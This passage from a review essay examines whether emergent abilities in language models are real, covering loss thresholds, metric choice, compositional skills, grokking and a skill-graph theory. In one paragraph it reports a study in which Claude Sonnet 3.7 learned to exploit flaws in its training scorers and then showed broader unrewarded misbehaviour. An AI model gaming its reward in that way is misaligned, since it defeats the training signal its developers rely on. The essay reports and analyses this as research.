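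Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted each checkpoint's results on 12 benchmarks against its training loss instead of the model's size.

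On eight tests, performance improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and two sets of school maths problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Checkpoints of all three model sizes followed the same curve. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

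To check whether accuracy was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three measures turned at about the same loss. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, which at first sight supports Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues explain why it does not. For one question, the score is

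Brier score = Σ (y − q)²

where the sum runs over the options, q is the model's probability for an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Take two models that know nothing about a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly. One always puts all its probability on option A, and its average Brier score is 1.5. The other always gives each option 25%, and its score is 0.75. Both have an accuracy of 25%. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by learning to spread its guesses, and only a score below 0.75 shows that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. In Du's experiment, the models passed 0.75 at the loss threshold.

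They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. By their estimate of the chance level on each of the four tasks shown, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance, so the smaller models' smoothly improving scores did not show improvement at the task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that a metric has to be compared with a sensible baseline and that continuity alone is not enough. Another continuous score, the probability of the correct answer's text, has the same problem. Du and colleagues note that the probability of wrong answers can rise at the same time, and that in earlier work by Xia and colleagues the two probabilities separated only towards the end of training.

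This is a good reply to the claim that progress is smooth throughout, but it does not establish a sudden leap. Du and colleagues describe the climb below a loss of 2.2 as gradual. Their curves do bend, however, so extrapolating from the flat part would fail to predict the climb.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that ignores how a model divides its probability among the wrong options. With this score, the jump in accuracy became a smooth rise on a Persian question-answering test, but the sharp increase remained on MMLU and arithmetic. Schaeffer and others later found that the probability used in this version tracks training computation more closely than the ordinary Brier score does.

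Wu and Lo also found that a flat average can hide a lot of change. They sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Below the threshold, as models grew, results on easy questions rose and then fell, while results on hard questions got worse and then improved. One hard question asks in which direction the second law of thermodynamics says heat doesn't flow. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't". Averaging cancelled much of this change, and the overall score stayed flat until results on both easy and hard questions were improving.

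Two further results come from continuous measures. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models to learn facts from synthetic biographies and found sharp transitions with model size in the loss on held-out text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), results from many training runs fell into separate clusters even when the researchers scored them by loss.

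### Loss as the measure of progress

Du and colleagues propose a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower training loss have it. Thresholds in model size then follow from the scaling law. If the amount of training data is fixed and the loss falls with size as

loss = L_∞ + (N_0/N)^a

where L_∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N_0 and a are positive constants, then a loss threshold η corresponds to a model size of

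N = N_0 × (η − L_∞)^(−1/a)

More training data lowers the loss at a given size, so the size threshold moves down while the loss threshold stays the same. This helps explain why the thresholds Wei and colleagues listed went out of date so quickly, and why Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. A practical drawback of using loss, which Du and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on the training text and on how the software splits that text into tokens. A loss of 2.2 in their models therefore cannot be compared directly with a loss of 2.2 in another laboratory's.

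The definition works only if models with equal loss have equal abilities, and there was already evidence against this. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) fitted a simple classifier to models' internal representations and found that larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2.0% to 6.9%. Du and colleagues answer that this applies to models trained almost to the lowest loss they can reach, and that training of large language models usually stops far short of that.

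Later studies give stronger evidence that loss does not fully determine ability. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that looped transformers, which run the text through the same layers several times, also did better on reasoning tasks than other models with equal loss. On tasks that depend on memorised facts, however, loss predicted performance very well. Training settings can also affect how well loss predicts ability. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, and some with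 a lower loss did worse on later tasks.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training Llama 2 models, which had learned mainly from English, on either Basque text alone or Basque with 20% English mixed in. At 13 billion parameters, the Basque-only model predicted Basque text very slightly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 2.79 against 2.82 for the mixed model. Yet it answered only 35.2% of Basque multiple-choice questions correctly, while the mixed model answered 42.5%. At 7 billion parameters, the mixed model's accuracy jumped by 8 points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only model showed no such jump.

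The Basque-only model had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues tested this with wordless puzzles, such as working out from a few examples that the task is to pick the largest of three numbers. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on these puzzles fell almost to zero in the first few steps and recovered only partly. The probabilities it assigned to exam answers also worsened immediately, but the gap in accuracy became prominent only around step 3,000. The probabilities, a continuous measure, showed the change earlier than accuracy did, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

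Berti and colleagues overstate the conflict when they call this a direct contradiction of Du's thesis. Du and colleagues made their claim for a fixed body of training text, and the two Basque models learned from different mixtures. Their loss on Basque prose is also a poor measure of whether they can still follow a pattern in a prompt. When the training data are the same, a model's loss does seem to be a good guide to its loss on other tests. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama with Mamba, a different type of network, and found that models with similar loss on the same data also had similar losses on many tests. But similar test losses do not guarantee similar accuracy, and the reasoning results suggest that loss does not fully reflect how a model uses its computation.

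### Smooth scores and the choice of metric

Even a smooth score would not show that the model changed smoothly inside, because an average can hide abrupt changes that happen at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra looked for such changes in a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. They split the change in loss on each token into contributions from movement in different directions in parameter space, then grouped tokens whose contributions changed together.

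Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, since only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry. When the loss curves were split by direction, the best group reached 97% carry tokens, and 36% of all groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss flattened. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for points of grammar. The method marks a breakthrough wherever a curve accelerates most, however mild the acceleration, so the count is better evidence of when learning happened than of how sudden it was. The choice of directions is also a choice of metric. Nobody has yet applied the method to large models.

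Barez and colleagues concluded in 2026, three years into the debate, that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

The abilities are real however researchers measure them. The largest GPT-3 model can add, whether its improvement with scale is plotted as a jump or a smooth curve. Jason Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this view, saying that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. A continuous score is better for forecasting, provided it measures the task and not just the spreading of guesses. But in a Stanford seminar, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group doubted that many of the capabilities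 people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability.

Sometimes the threshold is part of the task itself. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. Accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point, but someone who needs the whole job done sees a real jump in how often it succeeds.

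## The view that emergence is several different phenomena

Some researchers doubt that emergence is a single phenomenon. One reason is that people use the word for different things, so some arguments about emergence are about definitions. A separate claim is that the observed jumps in ability have unrelated causes. Scoring explains some jumps but not others, and the rest need not share a cause. Either claim could be true without the other, since even an agreed definition might cover several unrelated processes.

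### One word with several meanings

The meaning of "emergence" can shift even within one publication. Berti and colleagues mostly follow Wei's definition, but when they discuss deception and other harmful behaviour, they drop the reference to model size and use the word for anything that develops implicitly. Krakauer and colleagues find that most papers on language models use the word for the sudden appearance of an ability with scale. Others use it for an ability that nobody trained for, such as legal reasoning, or for an internal model of the world.

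Krakauer and colleagues want to replace all of these meanings with the one from complexity science. A physicist could in principle describe flowing water by the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and still predicts the flow. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, which means that someone who knows the bulk quantities gains almost nothing from the molecular detail. On this definition, emergence is a reorganisation of a system that makes such a coarser description possible. A language model would have an emergent ability if it performed the task and a small number of variables inside the network explained how, without reference to individual parameters.

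They list five conditions and apply the word when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly as a control variable changes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system holds a compressed representation of its data and uses it to work better or more cheaply.
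- New bases: the system acquires a small internal "alphabet" that can encode the regularities in the data.
- Generalisation: what the system learned on one task works on different ones.

Only criticality involves abruptness, and even there the new organisation is what makes it emergence. Emergence does not require a sudden change, since fluid dynamics works with or without one. A sudden change is also not enough to establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that does nothing useful until its last control loop is in place. Its performance then jumps, but only because the program is now complete.

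That example is awkward for the phase-transition view, which relies on mechanisms, such as induction heads, that do little until their last part forms. By this standard, the relevant evidence is Redwood Research's replacement of attention heads with simple rules, not the sudden improvement when induction heads form. The rule for the previous-token head reproduced nearly all of that head's effect, so it screens off the head's parameters almost completely, while the rule for the induction head does so only partly.

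Krakauer and colleagues also ask for stronger evidence of emergence from language models than from physical systems. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, a collective effect of its silicon and oxygen atoms that nobody designed. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases "knowledge-out", because complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb their structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually to fit human text, so an impressive ability might have been put in piece by piece, with no simpler organisation behind it. Test scores cannot rule this out, so researchers have to look inside the network.

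Their examples show what they would accept as emergence. A transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. They treat this as a possible case of compression, but note that a later study found something more like a bag of heuristics and that the evidence that the network uses the representation is weak. They reject double descent, in which a model's loss on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, because ordinary linear regression shows it too. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's work on an image network, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed form at the peak of the double descent.

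Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and concede that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested against it. One of the better candidates they describe comes from Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied abstract patterns, such as telling ABA from ABB whatever the letters stand for. Some attention heads in early layers convert tokens into abstract variables, heads in the middle layers continue the pattern in those variables, and later heads convert the result back into a token. A simple decoder identified the abstract variable with more than 98% accuracy on tokens it had not been fitted to. The same three stages appeared in models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families. Four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust version of the first stage and did badly on the task. These results come close to satisfying both Krakauer's definition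 and Wei's, but GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different data, so size may not explain the difference.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík also objects that Wei's definition is based only on outward behaviour. He imagines developers who build only very large models. They could not apply the definition because they would never see a small model fail, yet the abilities would still have causes. Havlík sees suddenness, unpredictability and the absence of explicit training as aspects of one phenomenon rather than rival definitions. The phenomenon is that a whole network has abilities that nobody can derive from the behaviour of its neurons.

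Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent only once someone has found a coarse mechanism inside the network, whereas Havlík calls it emergent because he thinks it could not be derived from any account of the individual neurons, even in principle. He points to a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting parameter by about 10^−10 can affect the trained network as much as redrawing all of them at random. But this sensitivity limits what anyone can foresee before training. It does not stop researchers from explaining a finished network, as the work on induction heads has partly done. Havlík's criterion also covers nearly everything a network can do, including his own example of recognising cats, so it cannot separate abilities that improve suddenly from those that improve steadily. The criterion used by Krakauer and colleagues is more useful for that purpose, because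 an ability can fail to meet it.

### Abilities that need several skills at once

A better definition of emergence would not explain the jumps. One proposed cause is that some tasks require several skills together. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set contained large red circles and the three kinds of image that differ from them in one property. The researchers then asked the model for combinations it had never seen.

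The model produced rough shapes and sizes by the 4th pass through the data, but coloured nearly everything red until about the 10th. Around the 20th it could make images that differed from the training set in one property. Around the 40th it rather suddenly produced small blue triangles, which differ in two. Okawa and colleagues scored each image with three classifiers, one per property. For small blue triangles, the product of the three probabilities jumped, while a score that added up the results for each property rose smoothly. The product had stayed low because the model learned to change colour last.

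They describe the effect with a simple formula. Suppose an ability needs n independent skills, the model has a probability p of learning each one at every training step, and it never forgets. The probability that it has all n skills by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of having any particular skill after 100 steps is 63%, but the chance of having all ten is 1%. After 300 steps, those chances are 95% and 60%.

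Requiring more skills lengthens the wait before an ability appears but does not shorten the climb that follows. With the same p, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 219 steps for one skill, 296 for ten and 306 for a hundred. Okawa and colleagues say that learning becomes much sharper as n grows, but this is true only relative to the length of the wait. Many abilities might still arrive close together because, under the formula, the time needed grows only with the logarithm of n. An ability that needs ten skills reaches 50% at step 269, and one that needs a hundred does so at step 495.

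This account differs from the measurement account, although its formula has the same form as the one Schaeffer and colleagues use for answers of several tokens.

Examiners choose to score whole answers, whereas a red triangle is wrong for anyone who asked for a blue one. Even so, someone who tracked the three skills separately would have expected the jump. The product of the three skills also cannot explain why colour came last, which had to do with blue being the rarer colour in the training images. Okawa and colleagues offer their result as a partial explanation of emergence. They compare their small models to laboratory mice, whose biology suggests hypotheses about humans but doesn't settle them.

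### Abilities that depend on examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that many of the reported abilities come from in-context learning. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effect of worked examples in the prompt from that of instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions. Without worked examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests recall of facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests the forms of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities combine in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. Where an instruction-tuned model succeeds without examples, they suspect that tuning has taught it to use the instruction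 much as it would use examples.

Berti and colleagues question whether Lu and colleagues' finding still holds, since later models are far stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored 96.4% on a set of school maths problems. But such scores are not a repeat of the experiment, because the later models have had instruction tuning, and Lu and colleagues would credit the tuning for the improvement. The theory's weakness is that few results could contradict it if success with examples counts as in-context learning and success without them counts as a hidden form of it. The clearest counterexample would be a model with no instruction tuning that solved a reasoning task from the question alone.

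Havlík objects that the prompt is part of the system. Nothing at the level of neurons distinguishes the examples from the question, so he sees no reason to credit the examples rather than the model. The experiment by Lu and colleagues is still valid, since a researcher can remove the examples and measure the effect on the score. But the objection suggests that they still need to explain how a model acquires in-context learning. If many abilities depend on in-context learning, many of the jumps may be one jump seen on different tests. Elhady's Basque experiment fits this reading, because the model that lost its in-context learning also did not show the later jump in exam accuracy.

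In-context learning may itself be more than one phenomenon. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that continue abstract patterns are largely different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the two. Models of different sizes also use examples differently. When the labels in the examples are swapped, small models keep to the labels' usual meanings, while larger ones can follow the swap.

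Evidence also suggests that improvements on different tests have different sources. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, compared the outputs of Pythia models with the frequency of related phrases in the training text. As the models grew, their outputs followed those frequencies more closely on trivia questions, with a correlation above 0.35 at 12 billion parameters, and less closely on school maths. Larger models apparently relied more on memory for trivia and less for maths. These are trends across model sizes, not jumps, but they make it harder to believe that scale improves performance through a single cause.

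### Gains during reinforcement learning

After training a model to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Ye and colleagues (2025), who rewarded correct answers and added a reward for exploration. Even a crude version of the exploration reward, which favoured longer answers with explicit steps whether or not they were right, led models to backtrack, check their work and try other approaches. Llama-3.1-8B gained 23% on a set of competition maths problems. With the reward for correctness alone, these behaviours appeared in only one of the combinations of model and subject that Ye and colleagues tested.

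A reward for length contains no information about how to check a calculation. The model must therefore have already had the ability to write such a check before the reinforcement learning, either from reading text or from worked demonstrations. Its productive use of that ability seems to be new. Ye and colleagues compared the trained model with a method that used the same number of tokens to generate many answers and pick the most common one. That method scored 11.6 points lower.

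Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the order of such gains. In eight models, routine steps such as arithmetic and substitution became reliable first. Later improvement came with more varied planning moves, such as branching or backtracking. In models that started out stronger, the first phase was weak or absent, presumably because they could already do the routine steps.

These gains are large but not clearly sudden. A more abrupt case comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied Claude Sonnet 3.7 as it learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its training tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, broader misbehaviour stayed flat for about 50 training steps and then rose sharply, although nobody had rewarded it. Changing the training prompts to present the exploits as acceptable reduced this broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the model had learned new exploits,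 but that most of the wider change was in when it used abilities it already had. Such a change in tendency fits poorly under a definition based on what small models cannot do.

Reinforcement learning can produce a sudden rise from a latent behaviour without any new mechanism. Suppose one adjustable parameter controls the probability p that a model shows some behaviour, through the usual S-shaped function, and each occurrence earns a reward of 1. Following the gradient of the expected reward gives

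rate of change of p = η × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. At p = 0.1% the growth is about 60,000 times slower than at p = 50%. The behaviour seems absent for a long time and then spreads quickly, because training can reinforce only what the model already produces. Real training adjusts billions of parameters and often rescales the rewards, so the numbers will differ. But a flat line followed by a steep one is no proof that the model has learned something new. Researchers can check by sampling the original model thousands of times and looking for the behaviour among its rare answers.

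### The candidates compared

Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of synthetic biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it lowers the loss most. Abilities can also disappear abruptly. Ma and colleagues (2026) compressed trained models with about 40 methods and found that performance declined slowly and then collapsed, for example when they stored each parameter in fewer than three bits.

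| Phenomenon | Variable | Under a continuous metric | Varies with the seed? | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's multi-digit arithmetic | Model size | Smoother, but with few models | Unknown | No credit for partly correct answers |
| MMLU exam questions | Training loss | The bend remains | Yes | Disputed; perhaps opposite trends on easy and hard questions |
| Induction heads | Training step | Remains | Unknown; one run per model | Two attention heads that work only together |
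| Unseen combinations in image models | Training step | Smooth if the properties are scored separately | Unknown | Every skill is needed at once |
| Tasks solved only with examples | Model size | Unknown | Unknown | In-context learning |
| Facts from a small part of the data | Model size; share of the data | Remains | Unknown | Competition for capacity |
| Grokking | Training steps on fixed data | Remains | Yes, in its timing | A general solution displaces a memorised one |
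| Misbehaviour after learned exploits | Reinforcement-learning step | Unknown | Unknown | Exploits carry over to other behaviour |
| Collapse under compression | Bits per parameter, or share removed | Remains | Unknown | The network runs out of redundancy |

These cases occur along different variables, so no single threshold could cover them all. But some of them have similar causes. Arithmetic, induction heads and combined image properties all involve a result that needs several parts at once. Grokking and the invented biographies both involve solutions or tasks that compete within one network. The column on seeds is mostly empty because large training runs are expensive and researchers rarely repeat them.

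### Whether one theory could still cover them

Someone who favours a single account can answer that this variety is weak evidence against it, since physicists describe systems as different as water and magnets with one theory of phase transitions. Near the critical point at the end of water's boiling line, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from the critical temperature. In magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, the magnetisation shrinks with the same power. Physicists call this universality, meaning that the behaviour near the critical point depends on a few general features of the system and not on the details of what it is made of.

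The reply is right that different materials and variables do not rule out a common theory. But physicists established universality by measuring those powers and finding that they matched, and no study behind the table has compared two of its phenomena in this way. Universality also applies to continuous transitions, and it sorts them into classes with different powers. A successful theory of this kind for neural networks might therefore still include several kinds of emergence.

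A few researchers have tried to find a common explanation in how networks learn. Davies (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, suggested that grokking and double descent both reflect a network learning patterns at different speeds, with rules of thumb first and more general patterns later. *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* links grokking to forgetting. It proposes that a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, becomes more stable across subtasks during grokking and less stable during forgetting, and it reports supporting evidence from a model with a billion parameters.

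Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to explain emergence together with grokking and double descent in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A network can memorise the training sums or learn the rule. Memorising more examples requires larger parameters, but the rule needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay penalises large parameters, so above some critical amount of data it favours the rule.

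The outcome then depends on the critical amount of data, which falls as networks grow, and on the number of examples a network can memorise, which rises. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to learn the rule almost perfectly, and one of width 32 needed 4,000. A network too small to memorise all its data memorises part of it and then learns some of the rule, which Huang and colleagues call progression. A network that can memorise everything but has less than the critical amount of data only memorises. With more data, it memorises first and learns the rule much later, which is grokking.

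Double descent occurs when the training data are scarce. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on new sums rose with network size, fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, then rose again. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy did not dip. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, and it did when they had the networks square the sum before taking the remainder.

To produce emergence, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 addition problems and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers, which the networks could only memorise. Accuracy on new additions stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than the size that was enough for addition alone. Huang and colleagues argue that a network can learn the rule for addition only once it has capacity left over after memorising. When they gave each task its own section of the feed-forward layers,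 the ability appeared in smaller networks. They suggest that a similar mixture exists in language models, which have to store many facts while learning general skills.

One result fits this explanation badly. If memorising uses up the capacity, more random problems should move the threshold to larger networks, but increasing their number had little effect. Huang and colleagues also ran each setting only three times and reported the best result, which shows what a network of a given size can do but not how often it succeeds.

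Huang and colleagues' framework only partly unifies grokking and progression. In grokking the parameters shrink as the rule takes over, because weight decay drives the change, but in progression they grow, because the network must learn the rule to reduce its training loss. The accuracy curves look alike but have different causes, which is close to what a defender of the several-phenomena view would say. The framework also assumes that a network sees the same examples many times, whereas ordinary language-model training keeps supplying new text. The narrower idea that tasks compete for capacity seems to carry over, since Gu and colleagues found a threshold of that kind in language models. But those models failed to memorise the rarer material, whereas in Huang's experiment memorising kept the networks from learning the rule.

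## The view that analysing gradient training is not enough

Huang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergence in how a network divides its capacity between memorising and learning rules. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take the scaling law as given, add assumptions about how text draws on skills, and work out how much a model's skills must improve as its loss falls, without modelling the inside of the network. They chose this approach because explaining such a range of phenomena solely by analysing gradient-based training "appears to call for new thinking".

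### Why Arora and Goyal start elsewhere

One obstacle, on this view, is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a language skill. Linguists and logicians have formal theories of grammar, inference and what speakers imply, but no single framework joins these theories and connects them to next-word prediction. As models grow, many skills also improve at about the same time, so a theory has to explain what links them. Models also combine skills flexibly when a prompt calls for it, but earlier attempts to define a "combination" mathematically became very technical.

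These are mostly difficulties in saying what a theory should explain. Even if a mathematician could solve the equations of training exactly for GPT-3, the solution would consist of 175 billion numbers and a loss curve, with nothing labelled as the ability to add. Arora and Goyal also note that the mathematics of training and generalisation has proved hard. The scaling law lets them avoid both problems. They compare it to the second law of thermodynamics, which describes matter in bulk without following each molecule.

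They want to explain why a model trained only to predict words acquires so many skills, and why it can combine them in ways that never appeared in its training text. They are not trying to explain sudden jumps. They write that performance can seem to change quickly on a graph with a logarithmic size axis but improves gradually on most tasks, so "slow emergence" would be the better term.

### Splitting the loss

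The average loss barely moves as models grow, which makes it hard to see how it could drive large changes in ability. The scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models is

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.86. Multiplying both N and D by ten lowers it to 1.73, a fall of only 7%.

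Most of that loss says nothing about the model's ability. After "she ordered a cup of", a human reader can't be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next, and neither could a perfect model. Let p be the probability that a human writer continues with a given word, and q the probability that the model assigns to it. Summing over all possible words, the expected loss splits into two parts:

Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

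The sum containing log(1/p) is the entropy, the inherent unpredictability of the text. The sum containing log(p/q) is the excess entropy, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the human ones. Arora and Goyal interpret the constant 1.61 as entropy and the rest of the formula as excess entropy. On that reading, Chinchilla's excess entropy, the part of the loss that reflects the model's mistakes, is about 0.25. The tenfold increase in parameters and data lowers the loss by 7% and halves the excess entropy to 0.12.

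They illustrate the link to ability with a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group, but a reader who knows something about demonstrations has no doubt that it means the councilmen. The entropy of the answer to "Who feared violence?" is therefore zero. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, all of it excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that cannot resolve them has excess entropy in many places. If the excess falls far enough, such errors must become rarer.

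Ordinary text does not come with questions that test comprehension, such as "Who feared violence?" Arora and Goyal therefore imagine a process that adds multiple-choice questions, known as cloze questions, to the model's test texts. The questions can be tailored to a particular model's misunderstandings. The theory assumes that the model's average loss on these questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess entropy in next-word prediction.

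The whole theory depends on this assumption, which has little support. Arora and Goyal prove that if a model's excess entropy on a word is ε, there is a two-option question that the model answers wrongly with probability at most √(2ε). But that question asks which of two long lists contains the next word, which is very different from asking who feared violence. The bound is also loose, since an excess of 0.02 allows an error rate of up to 20%.

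### Skills and texts as a random graph

The theory represents language as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Some points are texts, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, and the others are skills. A line joins a text to a skill if understanding the text requires that skill. Winograd's sentence requires resolving pronouns, understanding "because", and knowing something about permits and demonstrations. Another text with an ambiguous pronoun would probably require a very different set of skills alongside pronoun resolution. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that each text requires k skills drawn at random. They don't need a list of the skills, and there can be a huge number of them, as long as there are far more possible texts.

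Arora and Goyal define a model's competence on a skill as its success rate on the questions in texts that need the skill. When the model fails on a text, the failure counts against all k of the text's skills, even if only one caused it. This understates competence, but it means they don't need to define what a skill is or how skills combine.

A text counts as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least one half. The theorem concerns the share of failed texts, θ, which is at most 2δ if the average loss per text is δ.

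### What the theorem guarantees

If a model fails 10% of texts, its failure rate averaged over the skills is also 10%, but the failures could be concentrated on a few skills. Nobody knows where a trained model's errors fall. The training text came from the same graph as the test text, so the errors could depend on the graph in complicated ways. Arora and Goyal therefore allow for the worst case, in which an adversary who can see the whole graph chooses which texts the model fails.

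They prove that, with near certainty over the random graph, at least a share 1 − α of the skills fail on at most a share βθ of their texts, whichever texts the adversary picks, provided that

H(θ) < kθ × KL(βα‖α)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the share of texts that the model fails.
- k is the number of skills that each text needs.
- α is the share of skills left out of the guarantee.
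- β, which is greater than 1, is how many times the average failure rate the guarantee allows. The product αβ must be less than 1.
- H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts.
- KL(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how unlikely it is for a random share to come out as a when b is expected.

The proof first counts the ways the adversary can choose which of the N texts fail. There are about 2^(H(θ)N), with base-2 logarithms throughout. The failed texts have kθN lines to skills, and a given set containing a share α of the skills should receive about a share α of those lines. The chance that it receives a share βα instead is about 2^(−kθN × KL(βα‖α)). If the condition holds, the product of these two numbers is close to zero, so almost certainly no choice of failed texts gives such a set that share of the lines. The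 number of ways to choose the skills barely matters because there are far fewer skills than texts.

With θ = 0.1, k = 16 and α = 0.2, H(0.1) is 0.469 in base-2 logarithms, and dividing by kθ = 1.6 gives 0.293. KL(βα‖0.2) exceeds 0.293 once βα reaches about 0.485, so β is about 2.4. At least 80% of the skills therefore fail on at most about 24% of their texts. Simple averaging would guarantee only a failure rate of at most 50%, because if more than a fifth of all skills failed on more than half of their texts, the average would exceed 10%.

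The improvement comes from the random mixing of skills. Suppose the adversary wants to ruin a chosen fifth of the skills. An average text needs 3.2 of them. The tenth of texts that need the most of them need about 6.2 on average, so even if the model fails exactly those texts, the chosen skills fail only 6.2/3.2 times as often as the average skill, or about 19% of the time. The other ten or so skills in each failed text absorb the rest of the damage. Texts that use more skills make it harder to concentrate the errors:

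| Skills per text (k) | Highest failure rate guaranteed for the best 80% of skills, when 10% of texts fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, from averaging alone |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 24% |

Arora and Goyal conclude that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text if the loss falls equally fast on both. They extend the theorem to skills and texts of unequal frequency and find that common skills should reach a given level of competence before rare ones.

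Nothing in the condition produces a jump, because the guarantee tightens smoothly as θ falls. Random graphs are famous for sudden changes, and Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) presents those changes as the reason for choosing them. This theorem, however, uses randomness only to limit how far errors can cluster. (*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) does derive a steep rise from the point at which a random graph of skills joins up into one large connected piece.)

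The theorem's guarantee is also weak for real models. If Chinchilla's excess entropy of 0.25 is taken as δ, the model may fail up to half of all texts. With k = 16, the theorem guarantees only that, for 80% of skills, the model fails on at most about 95% of the associated texts. After two more tenfold increases in both parameters and data, the 95% bound would fall to about 30%. The theorem may still be informative about how fast skills improve, but it gives little idea of what a particular model can do.

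### From single skills to combinations

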